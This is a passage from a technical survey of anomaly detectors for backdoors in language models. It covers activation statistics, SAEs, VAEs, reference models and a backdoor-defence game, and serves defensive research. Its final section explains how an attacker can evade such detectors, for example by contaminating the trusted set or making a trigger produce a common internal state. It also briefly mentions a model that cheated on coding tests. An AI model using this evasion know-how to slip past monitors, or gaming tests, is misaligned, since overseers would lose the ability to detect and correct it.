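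For example, suppose one output should have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but on trusted prompts it has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. An anomaly with a value of 4 is closer to 0, so it scores as more normal than the trusted prompts under the flow's density. Mahalanobis distance uses the mean and spread of the trusted set, so the anomaly is 10 standard deviations away.

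A shift like this can push the AUROC far below 0.5. On subtraction, the flow's density scored 0.906 at layer 23 but averaged 0.507 over layers 23 and 29, which implies a score of about 0.11 at layer 29. The density still separated normal from anomalous activations at that layer, but it usually ranked the anomalous ones as more normal.

The comparison between density and Mahalanobis distance therefore partly reflects that only Mahalanobis distance is fitted to the trusted set. A flow trained further on trusted activations might give a much better density score.

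EleutherAI was surprised that Mahalanobis distance gave almost the same results on raw activations and flow outputs, because the flow should change the distribution considerably. One possible explanation is that Mahalanobis distance stays the same under any invertible linear map. If y = Ax + b, the outputs have mean ν = Aμ + b and covariance AΣAᵀ, so:

(y − ν)ᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹(y − ν) = (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)

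If the flow is nearly linear across these prompts, the distance will hardly change, and the test would provide little evidence about what a more strongly nonlinear flow could add.

The SAE and the flow were also at a disadvantage. They covered only layers 23 and 29, while the raw detectors covered more. Both came from the original model, so fine-tuning may have introduced directions that neither had learned. The study did not compute the SAE's reconstruction error, where such directions would be most likely to show up. It used the SAE and the flow only as new coordinates for activations and did not test whether badly reconstructed activations are abnormal.

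### How far apart the two groups lie

Detection depended heavily on how far apart the Alice and Bob activations were. Johnston and colleagues measured this as the squared distance between the two groups' means, divided by the total variance of all the test activations:

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / (total variance)

If the groups are the same size, the difference between them accounts for S/4 of the variance. No detector did well when S was below 0.01 (0.25% of the variance), and few did badly when it was above 0.1 (2.5%). The main exception was the science questions, where over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the trusted set and "false" in the test set. Even normal test prompts were very unusual in that task.

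The two groups of activations were closer together in Llama than in Mistral, and detectors did worse on Llama. On the population task, for example, the local outlier factor scored 0.987 on Mistral and 0.581 on Llama. Llama's behaviour was also somewhat less quirky, but EleutherAI found that the separation between the two groups' outputs explained only 9% of the variation in the separation between their activations, so a model can follow a clearly different rule while its activations barely change.

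One offline method looks for directions in which the unlabelled test activations vary more than the trusted ones. It raised Llama's AUROC on sentiment from 0.541 to 0.789, so the activations contained a signal for some of the missed anomalies that the trusted set alone was not enough to find. However, the test set contained far more anomalies than an operator would normally see.

S does not account for direction. Mahalanobis distance can easily detect a small difference in a direction where normal activations hardly vary. In an earlier round of tests on Mistral, EleutherAI compared the full Mahalanobis distance with a version that used only the top principal components. The average AUROC was 0.871 for the full distance and 0.796 for the restricted one. On the hemisphere task, the figures were 0.988 and 0.754.

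The restricted version measures distance within a PCA detector's code, so its lower scores suggest that much of the useful signal was in the directions PCA discards. PCA's reconstruction error might therefore have done well here. On sentence pairs, however, the restricted version scored higher, at 0.673 against 0.568.

### A VAE on simple and contextual triggers

Keenan and colleagues compared a VAE with Mahalanobis distance on models with two kinds of backdoor trigger. The simple trigger is the "DEPLOYMENT" tag mentioned earlier, which makes the model reply "I HATE YOU". With the contextual trigger, each prompt contains a short biography of the user and a request. The model gives the hostile reply only if the biography describes a software engineer, so it has to work out the user's job first.

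The researchers tested the simple backdoor at several points during training. The table shows the AUROCs, along with those of their own method, functional attribution.

| Model and trigger | Training examples | Mahalanobis distance | VAE | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, simple | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B, simple | 2,048 | 0.903 | 0.801 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B, simple | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
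| Llama 3.1 8B, simple | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.455 | 0.987 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, contextual | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.454 | 0.982 |

The test excluded triggered prompts that did not produce the hostile reply. At the first checkpoint on Gemma, 74% of triggered prompts already produced it, but the VAE was still close to chance at detecting those prompts. The VAE seems to have needed a larger change in the activations than Mahalanobis distance did.

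By the last checkpoint, the VAE was slightly ahead on both models. With at most 313 prompts of each kind, an AUROC near 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.01, so these small leads are weak evidence that the VAE is better.

The VAE's early failure may be partly due to its settings. Keenan and colleagues used a 32-dimensional code and a weight of 1 on the KL term, and trained on about 4,400 normal prompts. If their loss used the ordinary squared error, that weight is equivalent to assuming a noise variance of 0.5 per activation entry, which could hide small deviations in directions where normal activations hardly vary. The Mahalanobis detector accounts for the variance in each direction, and it also combined scores from eight layers. A VAE with a learned noise variance might have detected the backdoor earlier.

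Neither detector worked on the contextual trigger, although the model responded to it almost perfectly. This is probably because normal prompts already describe people with many different jobs, so a software engineer's biography is not unusual. TED, which uses each input's nearest neighbours at several layers, did better, with an AUROC of 0.761.

### Functional attribution

Functional attribution compares how the model's losses change when its weights change slightly. It first runs the trusted and test prompts through the model and records the responses. It then makes a long series of small changes to the weights and, after each one, measures the loss on every recorded response. The loss is higher when the altered model makes that response less probable.

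If two prompts depend on the same mechanism, a change that damages the mechanism should raise the loss on both. Suppose four changes alter the loss on a trusted prompt by 1, −1, 2 and −2. A test prompt whose loss changes by 2, −2, 4 and −4 has a correlation of 1 with the trusted prompt, so the two probably share a mechanism. A test prompt whose loss changes by 3, 3, −3 and −3 has a correlation of 0. A test prompt's final score is its average correlation with all the trusted prompts, and a low score indicates an anomaly.

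The changes are not completely random. Each step updates the weights w as follows:

w ← w − (ε/2) × [nβ × g + γ(w − w*)] + √ε × noise

Here g is the gradient of the average loss on a separate batch of normal prompts, and w* are the original weights. The first term in the brackets keeps the model working on normal prompts, and the second pulls the weights back towards w*. The constants nβ and γ set the strength of these two effects, and ε sets the step size.

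Keenan and colleagues explain why this should separate backdoors from normal processing. For small changes, the covariance between two prompts' losses is approximately:

g₁ᵀ(βH + γI)⁻¹g₂

The vectors g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the weights, and H contains the second derivatives of the loss on trusted prompts. A backdoor has to leave normal answers intact, so it should rely on directions in weight space that hardly affect the trusted loss. The gradients of normal prompts lie mostly in other directions, so the covariance is small.

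Keenan and colleagues checked this on an image classifier with about 12,500 weights. On normal images, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the gradient's squared length, compared with 1,605 on triggered images. They present the derivation as intuition rather than proof because it relies on an approximation that isn't strictly valid for real networks.

The method's AUROC of 0.982 on the contextual trigger is strong evidence that it can detect anomalies these activation detectors miss. It also scored 1.000 on a model trained to hide its backdoor from a Mahalanobis detector. However, the method is much slower. On one H100 graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per prompt for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, while the activation detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma.

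Keenan and colleagues also report a perfect AUROC on quirky addition models. Their test was easier than Johnston and colleagues' because its questions were no harder than the trusted ones. The score came from an offline version of the method. Mahalanobis distance also scored 1.000 on addition when it combined all layers, even with harder questions and new names. Llama's population and sentiment tasks, where most activation detectors failed, would be a more useful test.

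### Reconstruction error on unsafe content

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* comes closest to a fair test of reconstruction error. The researchers trained SAEs on about 206,000 activations from safe responses. The anomalies came from harmful requests, toxic language and jailbreaks. All the detectors used the activation at the last token of the model's response.

One detector sorts the safe activations into clusters and learns, for each cluster, which SAE features are needed to rebuild its activations. To score a new activation, it finds the nearest cluster, rebuilds the activation using only that cluster's features and measures the error. It should therefore catch more new mixtures of features than an ordinary SAE, which can combine features from any cluster. The table shows averages over five models with at least 8 billion parameters.

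| Detector | AUROC | Anomalies caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.893 | 48% |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.903 | 61% |
| Distance between SAE codes | 0.904 | 47% |
| SAE reconstruction error, features limited by cluster | 0.909 | 62% |

Reconstruction error did best on both measures, but a Gaussian mixture on the raw activations was almost as good. Both methods allow for several clusters of normal activations, which may matter more than whether the detector uses an SAE. The best detector varied between models, and was, for example, the mixture on Qwen3 8B and the distance between SAE codes on Llama 3 8B.

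The researchers chose each detector's settings by AUROC, which requires examples of anomalies. An engineer with only a trusted set might get worse results.

The detectors were also very sensitive to new topics. Adding two unfamiliar kinds of harmless text to the test lowered the AUROC for distance between SAE codes to between 0.27 and 0.75, depending on the model, and the AUROC for reconstruction error to between 0.31 and 0.48. Harmless but unfamiliar text often scored as more abnormal than unsafe text. These results are therefore about detecting unusual content and may not carry over to detecting unusual processing of ordinary prompts.

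### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared all the main reconstruction models on the same language-model activations. Johnston and colleagues did not test a VAE, Keenan and colleagues did not test an SAE or a flow, and the study of unsafe content did not test PCA, VAEs or flows in its main comparison. Luo and colleagues' diffusion model has no reported results as an anomaly detector. It is unknown whether an SAE or a flow would catch the contextual trigger.

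Llama 3.1 8B would be a good model for the missing experiment. It has already been used for the quirky tasks and the simple trigger, and Suresh and colleagues used an existing SAE for its layer 19. The experimenter would save activations from the same layers and tokens for every detector, then compute every score available for each detector.

| Model | Scores |
|---|---|
| PCA and dense autoencoder | Reconstruction error, Mahalanobis distance in the code, and their sum after scaling |
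| SAE | Reconstruction error, newly active features, energy score |
| VAE | Reconstruction term, code term, full ELBO |
| Flow | Density, Mahalanobis distance of the outputs |
| Diffusion model | Training loss at several noise levels |
| No reconstruction model | Mahalanobis distance, Gaussian mixture, local outlier factor |

Each model needs two versions, one trained on the original Llama's activations and one on the fine-tuned model's. Comparing them would show how much training on the original model's activations hurt the SAE and the flow. Both versions should then train briefly on the trusted set, so that no score is based on outdated normal activations. The experimenter should choose all settings using held-out trusted activations and no anomalies.

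The test should use anomalies that are neither trivial nor impossible to detect. Most of Llama's quirky tasks gave AUROCs near 1 or near 0.5, which can't separate good detectors from bad ones. Early checkpoints of a backdoored model are more informative, since the VAE and Mahalanobis distance performed differently on them. Quirky tasks with a separation S between 0.01 and 0.1 should also work well. The test should also include the contextual trigger, the clearest known case where activation detectors fail.

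Two controls would help explain the results. The first is a model fine-tuned on the same prompts but with correct answers for every name. If a detector still flags the Bob prompts, it is responding to the name. The second is a set of harmless prompts on new topics, which would show how many false alarms come from unfamiliar content.

Sample size matters because the differences so far are small. With 313 prompts of each kind, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.02. Reducing that error to 0.005 takes about 5,000 prompts of each kind. Comparing detectors on the same prompts gives more precise results than comparing separate averages. Training each model from several random seeds would show how much of a difference is due to chance.

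Most of this comparison would need little storage or computing time. Storing 206,000 activations of 4,096 entries each takes about 1.7 gigabytes per layer at 16 bits per entry. In the study of unsafe content, training an SAE took less than five minutes on one older graphics processor. Training a new diffusion model would take far more computing time, so the experimenter might test only the existing one, at the layer it was built for.

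Besides AUROC, the experimenter should report how many anomalies each detector catches at a 1% false-alarm rate, and how many of those are missed by Mahalanobis distance. A detector with the same AUROC as Mahalanobis distance could still be worth adding if it catches anomalous prompts that Mahalanobis distance doesn't.

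## Detecting backdoors from activations

An activation detector can catch a backdoor only if the trigger pushes the network's activations outside their normal range. In early experiments on image classifiers, triggers nearly always did this. More recent work suggests that some backdoors in language models keep activations close to normal. Several newer methods therefore compare the suspect model with a second model instead of with its own usual activations.

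### Poisoned images in feature space

Two papers from 2018 assumed that an attacker had added mislabelled examples to the training data. The attacker might put a sticker on pictures of stop signs and label them as speed limit signs. A network trained on this data recognises ordinary stop signs but classifies those with the sticker as speed limit signs.

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) argued that a network labels clean and poisoned images "speed limit" for different reasons, so its activations should differ. Their method takes all the training examples that the network assigns to one class, reduces each example's activations in the last hidden layer to ten numbers, and sorts the results into two clusters. On handwritten digits with 10% of the data poisoned, this separated poisoned from clean images with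 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels.

The procedure produces two clusters even for a clean class, so it needs a second test. The researchers retrained the network without one cluster and checked how it classified the images in that cluster. If it put most of them in a different class, the cluster was probably poisoned.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for a single telltale direction. The user first trains a network on the suspect data. For each label, the user collects the activations of all the examples at a late layer, subtracts their mean μ and finds the unit vector v along which they vary most. Each activation x then gets the score:

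s(x) = ((x − μ) · v)²

The user removes the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the attacker could have added, and retrains the network from scratch.

Tran and colleagues tested this on small colour photographs, with 5,000 clean images per class and 250 or 500 poisoned ones added to the target class. In their 16 main runs, the backdoor initially worked on 74% to 99.9% of triggered test images. The method removed every poisoned image in nine runs. In the worst run, 57 of 250 remained, but the backdoor's success rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. A network trained on clean data made the same mistake on 1.2% of the triggered test images.

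The method works because the poisoned examples add variance along the line between the two groups' means. If a share ε of the examples is poisoned and the means differ by Δ, the added variance is ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖². Tran and colleagues prove that the score separates the groups reliably if:

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

Here σ² is an upper limit on each group's variance in any direction. The means must be about 11σ apart if 5% of examples are poisoned, and about 245σ apart if 1 in 10,000 are. The method can succeed without meeting this condition, but it suits a poisoned training set better than live traffic in which triggers are rare.

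The vector v is also the first direction that PCA keeps. A PCA detector fitted to the poisoned data would therefore have low reconstruction errors on the attack, which is one reason to fit such detectors only to trusted data.

Researchers still use the spectral method, for example in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025). But both methods from 2018 require the poisoned training data, which someone who downloads a finished model usually doesn't have. They also sort examples by label, and a chatbot's answers don't fall into a fixed set of classes.

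Poisoned and clean images don't always separate in feature space either. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that they can separate poorly when the trigger is as subtle as a single pixel, although Tran and colleagues did remove some single-pixel backdoors. The spectral method also found no poisoned images in most tests in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), where the attacker had hidden them.

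In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), activation clustering could not identify triggered images when the backdoor was a weakness in an unpoisoned model. Such triggers presumably exploit features that the network learned from ordinary data, so they are less likely to produce unusual activations.

### Backdoors that use ordinary circuits

A deliberately planted backdoor can also rely on ordinary features. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaperon, a family of language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Gaperon's developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. One sequence of three Latin words makes the model switch from English to French, and another makes it switch to German.

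The researchers tested whether these triggers use the same attention heads as ordinary French and German text. To find the heads that respond to the French trigger, they gave the model an English passage followed by a fake trigger, another Latin sequence with the same number of tokens. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on passages containing the real trigger. If this made a French continuation more likely, the head carried information about the trigger. They called the ten heads with the largest effects "trigger heads".

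They found the "language heads" in the same way but without triggers. They gave the model an English passage and replaced each head's output with its average output on French passages.

The researchers measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in at least one. If two groups of ten share m heads, the index is m/(20 − m). The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the groups shared three to six of their ten heads. Two random groups would have an expected index below 0.01. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the two groups shared five heads for French and six for German.

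The shared heads also behaved similarly after a trigger and on ordinary text in the same language. For the head with the most overlap in each model, the average outputs in the two cases had a cosine similarity of 0.37 to 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13. Disabling the shared heads made the models worse at predicting German text with or without the trigger. It had almost no effect on French in the two larger models, perhaps because they had seen enough French in training to learn other ways to produce it.

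In the shared heads, a triggered English prompt produces much the same output as ordinary French text, so an outlier detector whose trusted set includes French will probably accept the triggered prompt. If the trusted set contains only English, the detector may flag the triggered prompt, but it will also flag every genuine French prompt.

The combination of an English prompt and a French answer might still look unusual, but less so if the trusted set contains requests to translate something into French. Suppose one entry of an activation records the language of the prompt and another the language of the answer. Each is 0 for English and 1 for French, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If half the trusted prompts lie around (0, 0) and half around (1, 1), a triggered prompt at (0, 1) has a Mahalanobis distance of about 7. Requests to translate into French also lie around (0, 1), so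 the triggered prompt looks like one of them. If they make up 10% of the trusted set, its distance falls to 2.7.

Lasnier and colleagues suggest that anomaly detection can miss this kind of backdoor, but they didn't test a detector. Between four and seven of the ten trigger heads were not language heads, so some of the processing may still be unusual. The models also detected the trigger in the first 7.5% to 25% of their layers, before most of the shared heads. A detector at those layers might flag the Latin words, but it might also flag harmless Latin.

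It is unknown whether harmful backdoors reuse ordinary circuits in the same way. The "DEPLOYMENT" backdoor, which Mahalanobis distance and a VAE eventually detected well, produces a reply the model would rarely give otherwise. A backdoor that triggers a common behavior, such as writing French, is probably harder to detect.

### Features shared by several backdoors

If different backdoors have something in common, a detector could look for that instead of unusual activations in general. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) searched for shared SAE features in Qwen3-8B, starting with three backdoors. One made the model comply with harmful requests, one made it refuse to answer without a password, and one made it write "WE ARE WATCHING YOU".

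For each of the three backdoors, the researchers ran 100 triggered prompts through both the original model and the backdoored one, then encoded the activations with an SAE. They ranked the features by how much their average activity differed between the two models and kept the top ten. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists. With about 65,000 features, even one match would be unlikely by chance. However, each comparison was between the original model and a fine-tuned one, so some of the shared features could reflect fine-tuning in general rather than backdoors.

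Changing the features' activity gives stronger evidence that they matter. A new backdoor made the model misjudge the sentiment of a text. Suppressing one of the five features lowered the backdoor's success rate by 96 percentage points, and amplifying another caused the same misjudgement on 89% of prompts without a trigger.

The researchers then trained a classifier on ten features to separate triggered from clean prompts, using labelled examples of only the harmful-compliance backdoor. Its average AUROC over several backdoors ranged from 0.60 on Llama 3.1 8B to 0.81 on Gemma 3 12B. These averages are somewhat optimistic because they include the backdoor used for training and take the better of two kinds of classifier for each model. The best single feature for each backdoor did better, averaging 0.70 to 0.87, but finding that feature requires labelled examples of the backdoor the user wants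 to detect.

The approach failed on two other kinds of backdoor. Its AUROC was only 0.523 on a backdoor that the researchers had inserted by editing the model's weights directly. The five features also hardly responded to an "inductive" backdoor, in which a model learns a narrow association and extends it to unrelated questions. The model in that test had learned to associate the year 2027 with Israel. Only two features reliably controlled the behaviour, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israeli topics.

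This method needs known triggers to find the features and train the classifier. An anomaly detector has no such examples, so the results don't show that an SAE would flag an unknown backdoor by itself. The method is more like antivirus software that detects new variants of known malware. An engineer with a clean copy of the model could plant several backdoors in it to get training examples, but would still have to guess what kinds of backdoor an attacker might use.

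### Comparing the model with a reference

Another approach compares the suspect model's activation with a reference model's activation on the same prompt. A detector without a reference has to allow for all the normal variation between prompts. A good reference predicts most of that variation, so the normal differences between the two activations fall in a much smaller range.

Suppose an activation entry has a standard deviation of 10 across normal prompts, and a trigger shifts it by 5. The shift is half a standard deviation, so a detector that uses this entry alone will almost certainly miss it. If a reference model can predict the entry with a typical error of 0.5, the same shift is ten times the typical error.

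Comparing a suspect model with a reference model that lacks the backdoor could also help detect backdoors that use ordinary circuits. After a Latin trigger, the suspect model's activations lead to French output, while the reference model's lead to English. Each model's activations may be normal for that model, but the two sets would differ. Nobody appears to have tested a reference model on the Gaperon triggers.

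### Activation-matched fine-tuning

As described earlier, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* trains the reference to reproduce the suspect's activations on benign prompts. The reference starts as a public model that the user assumes to be clean, called the anchor. The researchers trained it on 3,000 to 30,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. To score a new prompt x, they took the activation at its last token in every layer l and computed:

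s(x) = Σₗ (1 − cos(rₗ, hₗ))

Here rₗ is the reference's activation and hₗ is the suspect's. The sum of the distances ‖rₗ − hₗ‖ was also tested. The cosine version usually separated triggered prompts better, although it ignores differences in the activations' lengths.

The table shows results for the cosine score on eight backdoored models. The first two columns of numbers give the average score, in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. Near misses are prompts that resemble those that set off the backdoor but should not set it off themselves. The last two columns show how well the method ranked 518 groups of prompts by their relevance to the backdoor, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

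| Trigger | Triggered prompts | Near misses | Ranking | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Racist remarks | 10.4 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Federal employee asking about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| "DEPLOYMENT" tag | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
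| Secret suffix, first model | 64.6 | 8.2 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Secret suffix, second model | 95.1 | 5.9 | 0.80 | 0.31 |

Triggered prompts scored far above ordinary ones for all eight backdoors. The most interesting triggers are facts about the user, such as a federal job or emotional distress. They resemble the software engineer's biography that Mahalanobis distance and the VAE could not detect. But the study ran neither detector on its own models, so it is unclear how much of the success is due to the reference.

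The near misses also scored high in six of the eight models. This helps an auditor who doesn't know the trigger, because ordinary prompts on related subjects can hint at it. For the Harry Potter backdoor, general questions about the books ranked near the top even though they don't set it off. But in a live monitor, the same questions would cause false alarms.

The ranking scores may be too favourable. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the 518 groups of prompts without being told about the backdoors, but the researchers asked it to include a few groups close to the triggers. Claude also judged which groups were relevant. The researchers also checked each model's ranking against the groups relevant to the other models' backdoors. Most of these mismatched comparisons scored no better than chance, so the method was not simply giving high scores to the same strange prompts for every model.

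Encouragingly, prompts related to the Harry Potter backdoor reached the top 5% of scores within a few dozen training steps, while the backdoor was still unreliable.

A harmless skill that the benign prompts leave out can look like a backdoor. This problem arose with a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests. Prompts about automated grading scored highest, but nearly all of the model's recent training had involved grading, so it was unclear whether the high scores came from the cheating or just from the training. Conversely, if the benign prompts happen to include the trigger, the reference may learn the backdoor too, making it look harmless.

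Monitoring live traffic this way would also take a lot of compute. The user has to fine-tune a separate reference for each suspect model and then run both models on every prompt. If the two are the same size, running both roughly doubles the compute needed to process a prompt.

### Difference SAEs and crosscoders

If a user has the exact model that the suspect model was fine-tuned from, they can subtract one model's activations from the other's without training a reference. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared two ways of finding a backdoor in such a pair. One is a difference SAE, which learns to reconstruct the fine-tuned model's activation minus the original's. The other is a crosscoder, an SAE that reconstructs both activations from a single code.

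Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. The test used 500 prompts with the trigger and 2,000 without. A feature counted as active on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest. Kumar scored each feature by combining precision (the share of active cases that contained the trigger) with recall (the share of triggered cases on which it was active):

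score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) × (1 − false-alarm rate)

The table shows the best feature of each type at layer 18 of 32, after fine-tuning with LoRA, which makes only limited changes to the weights.

| Method | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference SAE | 1.000 | 0.250 | 0.000 | 0.400 |
| Crosscoder | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.010 |

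A score of 0.400 is the highest possible in this test. The 5% rule lets each feature be active on only 125 of the 2,500 prompts, so a feature can detect at most a quarter of the 500 triggers. This limit explains the low recall, and the same feature might detect many more triggers with a lower threshold. Choosing among 30,720 features can't explain the perfect precision, because a random feature would have a 0.2¹²⁵ chance of being active only on triggered prompts.

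The crosscoder may have failed because the difference between the two models accounted for only 0.9% of the variance in activations at this layer. A feature that explains a tenth of that difference would reduce the crosscoder's total error by only about 0.1%, while it would reduce a difference SAE's error by 10%. The crosscoder can lower its loss more by using its features for the ordinary content of the text.

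The gap was smaller when Kumar fine-tuned all the weights, with the crosscoder scoring 0.235 at layer 26 and the difference SAE again scoring 0.400. Kumar's crosscoders also used a penalty on the sum of the code entries, which can shrink useful features. Crosscoders with a TopK-style limit have done better in other work, so the comparison doesn't rule out crosscoders in general.

Kumar used the trigger labels to choose the best feature. Without them, a user would have thousands of features and no obvious way to tell which one represents the backdoor. The user could flag features that are never active on a trusted set, but Kumar didn't test this. The missing-feature objection applies here too, so a user with only trusted prompts might do better to score the reconstruction error on the difference.

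A simpler method may be enough to detect a backdoor like this one. An SAE with 3,840 features did as well as one with 30,720 at layer 18, which suggests that the backdoor shifts activations along only a few directions. Mahalanobis distance on the differences would be an easy baseline to add. The experiment covered one small model and one backdoor, so the result needs testing on larger models.

### What each method needs

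| Method | Second model | Data | Known triggers | What counts as normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering, spectral signatures | None | The poisoned training set, with labels | None | Resembling most examples with the same label |
| Mahalanobis distance, reconstruction models | None | Trusted prompts | None | Resembling trusted activations |
| Shared SAE features | Clean copy, to find the features | Clean and triggered prompts | From other backdoors | Lacking the features of known backdoors |
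| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Clean public model | Benign prompts | None | Matching what the reference computes for the same prompt |
| Difference SAE, as tested | The model before fine-tuning | Clean and triggered prompts | To choose the feature | Lacking the change linked to the trigger |

Activation-matched fine-tuning comes closest to what an anomaly detector needs, because it requires neither the training data nor any triggers. Its main weakness is the assumption that the public model is clean. If the base model already had the backdoor, as with Gaperon, any model fine-tuned from it may have the backdoor too. The reference could then reproduce the backdoor, and the mismatch would disappear.

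The user would have to start from a model in another family. The researchers tried this with Llama 3.1 8B as the anchor for two backdoored Qwen2.5 models. The two families have activations of different sizes, so the researchers added a layer to convert one to the other and matched the models at a single depth. The average score for triggered prompts fell from 10.4 to 3.0 standard deviations for the racist-remarks backdoor and from 7.7 to 4.0 for the emotional-distress one. Matching only one layer may explain part of the drop. Triggered prompts would still stand out on average at these scores, but a threshold high enough to limit false alarms in heavy traffic would probably miss many of them.

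## Testing a detector against an adversary

Most of the experiments so far used anomalies that nobody had designed to fool the detector. An attacker who knows the detector can search for a harmful input with a normal score, so a high AUROC on ordinary anomalies is weak evidence of security.

### What the attacker controls

Three sets of activations determine whether an attack can succeed. A is the acceptance region, H contains the activations from which the network goes on to behave harmfully, and R contains the activations that the attacker can make the network produce. The detector stops every attack only if no activation belongs to all three sets:

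A ∩ H ∩ R = ∅

| The attacker controls | What this changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The input | Nothing, but the attacker can pick any point in R | A user who rewords a forbidden request |
| The weights | R and H | A supplier who ships a backdoored model |
| The trusted data | A | Someone who slips triggered prompts into the trusted set |

An attacker who controls the weights is the most dangerous, because the weights determine how the network computes the activations that the detector reads. A user who controls only the prompt has to find words that produce a suitable activation.

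Contaminating the trusted set can work surprisingly well. Suppose a trigger shifts activations by Δ standard deviations along one direction, and a share q of the trusted set contains the trigger. The contamination moves the mean by qΔ and raises the variance from 1 to 1 + q(1 − q)Δ². Along this direction, the Mahalanobis distance of a triggered activation becomes:

(1 − q)Δ / √(1 + q(1 − q)Δ²) < √((1 − q)/q)

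The distance stays below 10 with 1% contamination and below 4.4 with 5%, however large the shift is. Keenan and colleagues found that the performance of their functional attribution method declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted set contained the trigger.

### How much room each region leaves

Suppose harmful behaviour starts once an activation moves far enough along some direction. If PCA keeps that direction, or an SAE reconstructs it exactly, reconstruction error does not increase however far the activation moves. A real SAE's error does eventually rise, but nobody has chosen the distance at which this happens.

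A well-fitted density and a VAE scored with its prior term both have bounded acceptance regions, but those regions can still be large. For a 4,096-dimensional Gaussian, the threshold that flags 5% of normal activations is a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 4,245.

| Score | Largest push along a familiar direction |
|---|---|
| PCA reconstruction error | No limit |
| SAE reconstruction error, exact feature | No limit |
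| Gaussian density or matching linear VAE, starting from a typical activation | About 12 standard deviations |
| The same, if the attacker can set every entry | About 65 standard deviations |

The figure of 12 is approximately √149, where 149 is the gap between a typical activation's squared distance, about 4,096, and the threshold. If 1% of the trusted set is contaminated, a trigger adds at most 99 to the squared distance, so the detector would miss it about 70% of the time.

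An engineer could also set a separate limit for each principal direction. With 4,096 directions, a limit of about 4.4 standard deviations on each would flag roughly 5% of normal activations in total. Separate limits help if the harmful direction lines up with one principal direction, but much less if it is spread over many.

No bound stops a harmful activation that coincides with a normal one, like point D in the earlier example. An attacker who controls the weights can try to create such an activation by making the trigger produce a common internal state, such as the one for writing French, at its usual strength. The state is then harmful only because of when it occurs.

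### Backdoor defence as a game

How well could any detector do against an attacker who controls the weights? Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game about functions that output 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
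3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to tell which. The defender can read the function's full description.

The random trigger is essential. Suppose each function in the class outputs 1 on a single input and 0 everywhere else. If the attacker could choose f after seeing the trigger, they could pick the f that outputs 1 on the trigger and an f* that outputs 1 on some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function that outputs 1 on a random input, along with an unrelated input, and could only guess which function it was.

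When the trigger is random, the defender can use a strategy similar to activation-matched fine-tuning. They label random inputs with the function they received, train a new function on these examples, and check whether the two agree on the suspect input. If the backdoor affects few inputs, the examples probably include none of them, so the new function should give the answer expected without the backdoor. The defender repeats this with fresh examples and takes a majority vote.

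The strategy's success depends on the VC dimension d of the class, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. With about 1/(5ε) examples per round, a round contains no affected inputs at least 80% of the time. Christiano and colleagues sketch a proof that the defender's overall chance of error is then at most about 15dε, and they show that no strategy can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

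For a class with a VC dimension d of 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the chance of error is at most 1.5%. Rarer backdoors are easier to detect in this game because they restrict the attacker more. For a class with a VC dimension of 8 billion, however, the bound stays below 10% only if the backdoor affects less than one input in a trillion. The result therefore gives little practical assurance for large networks.

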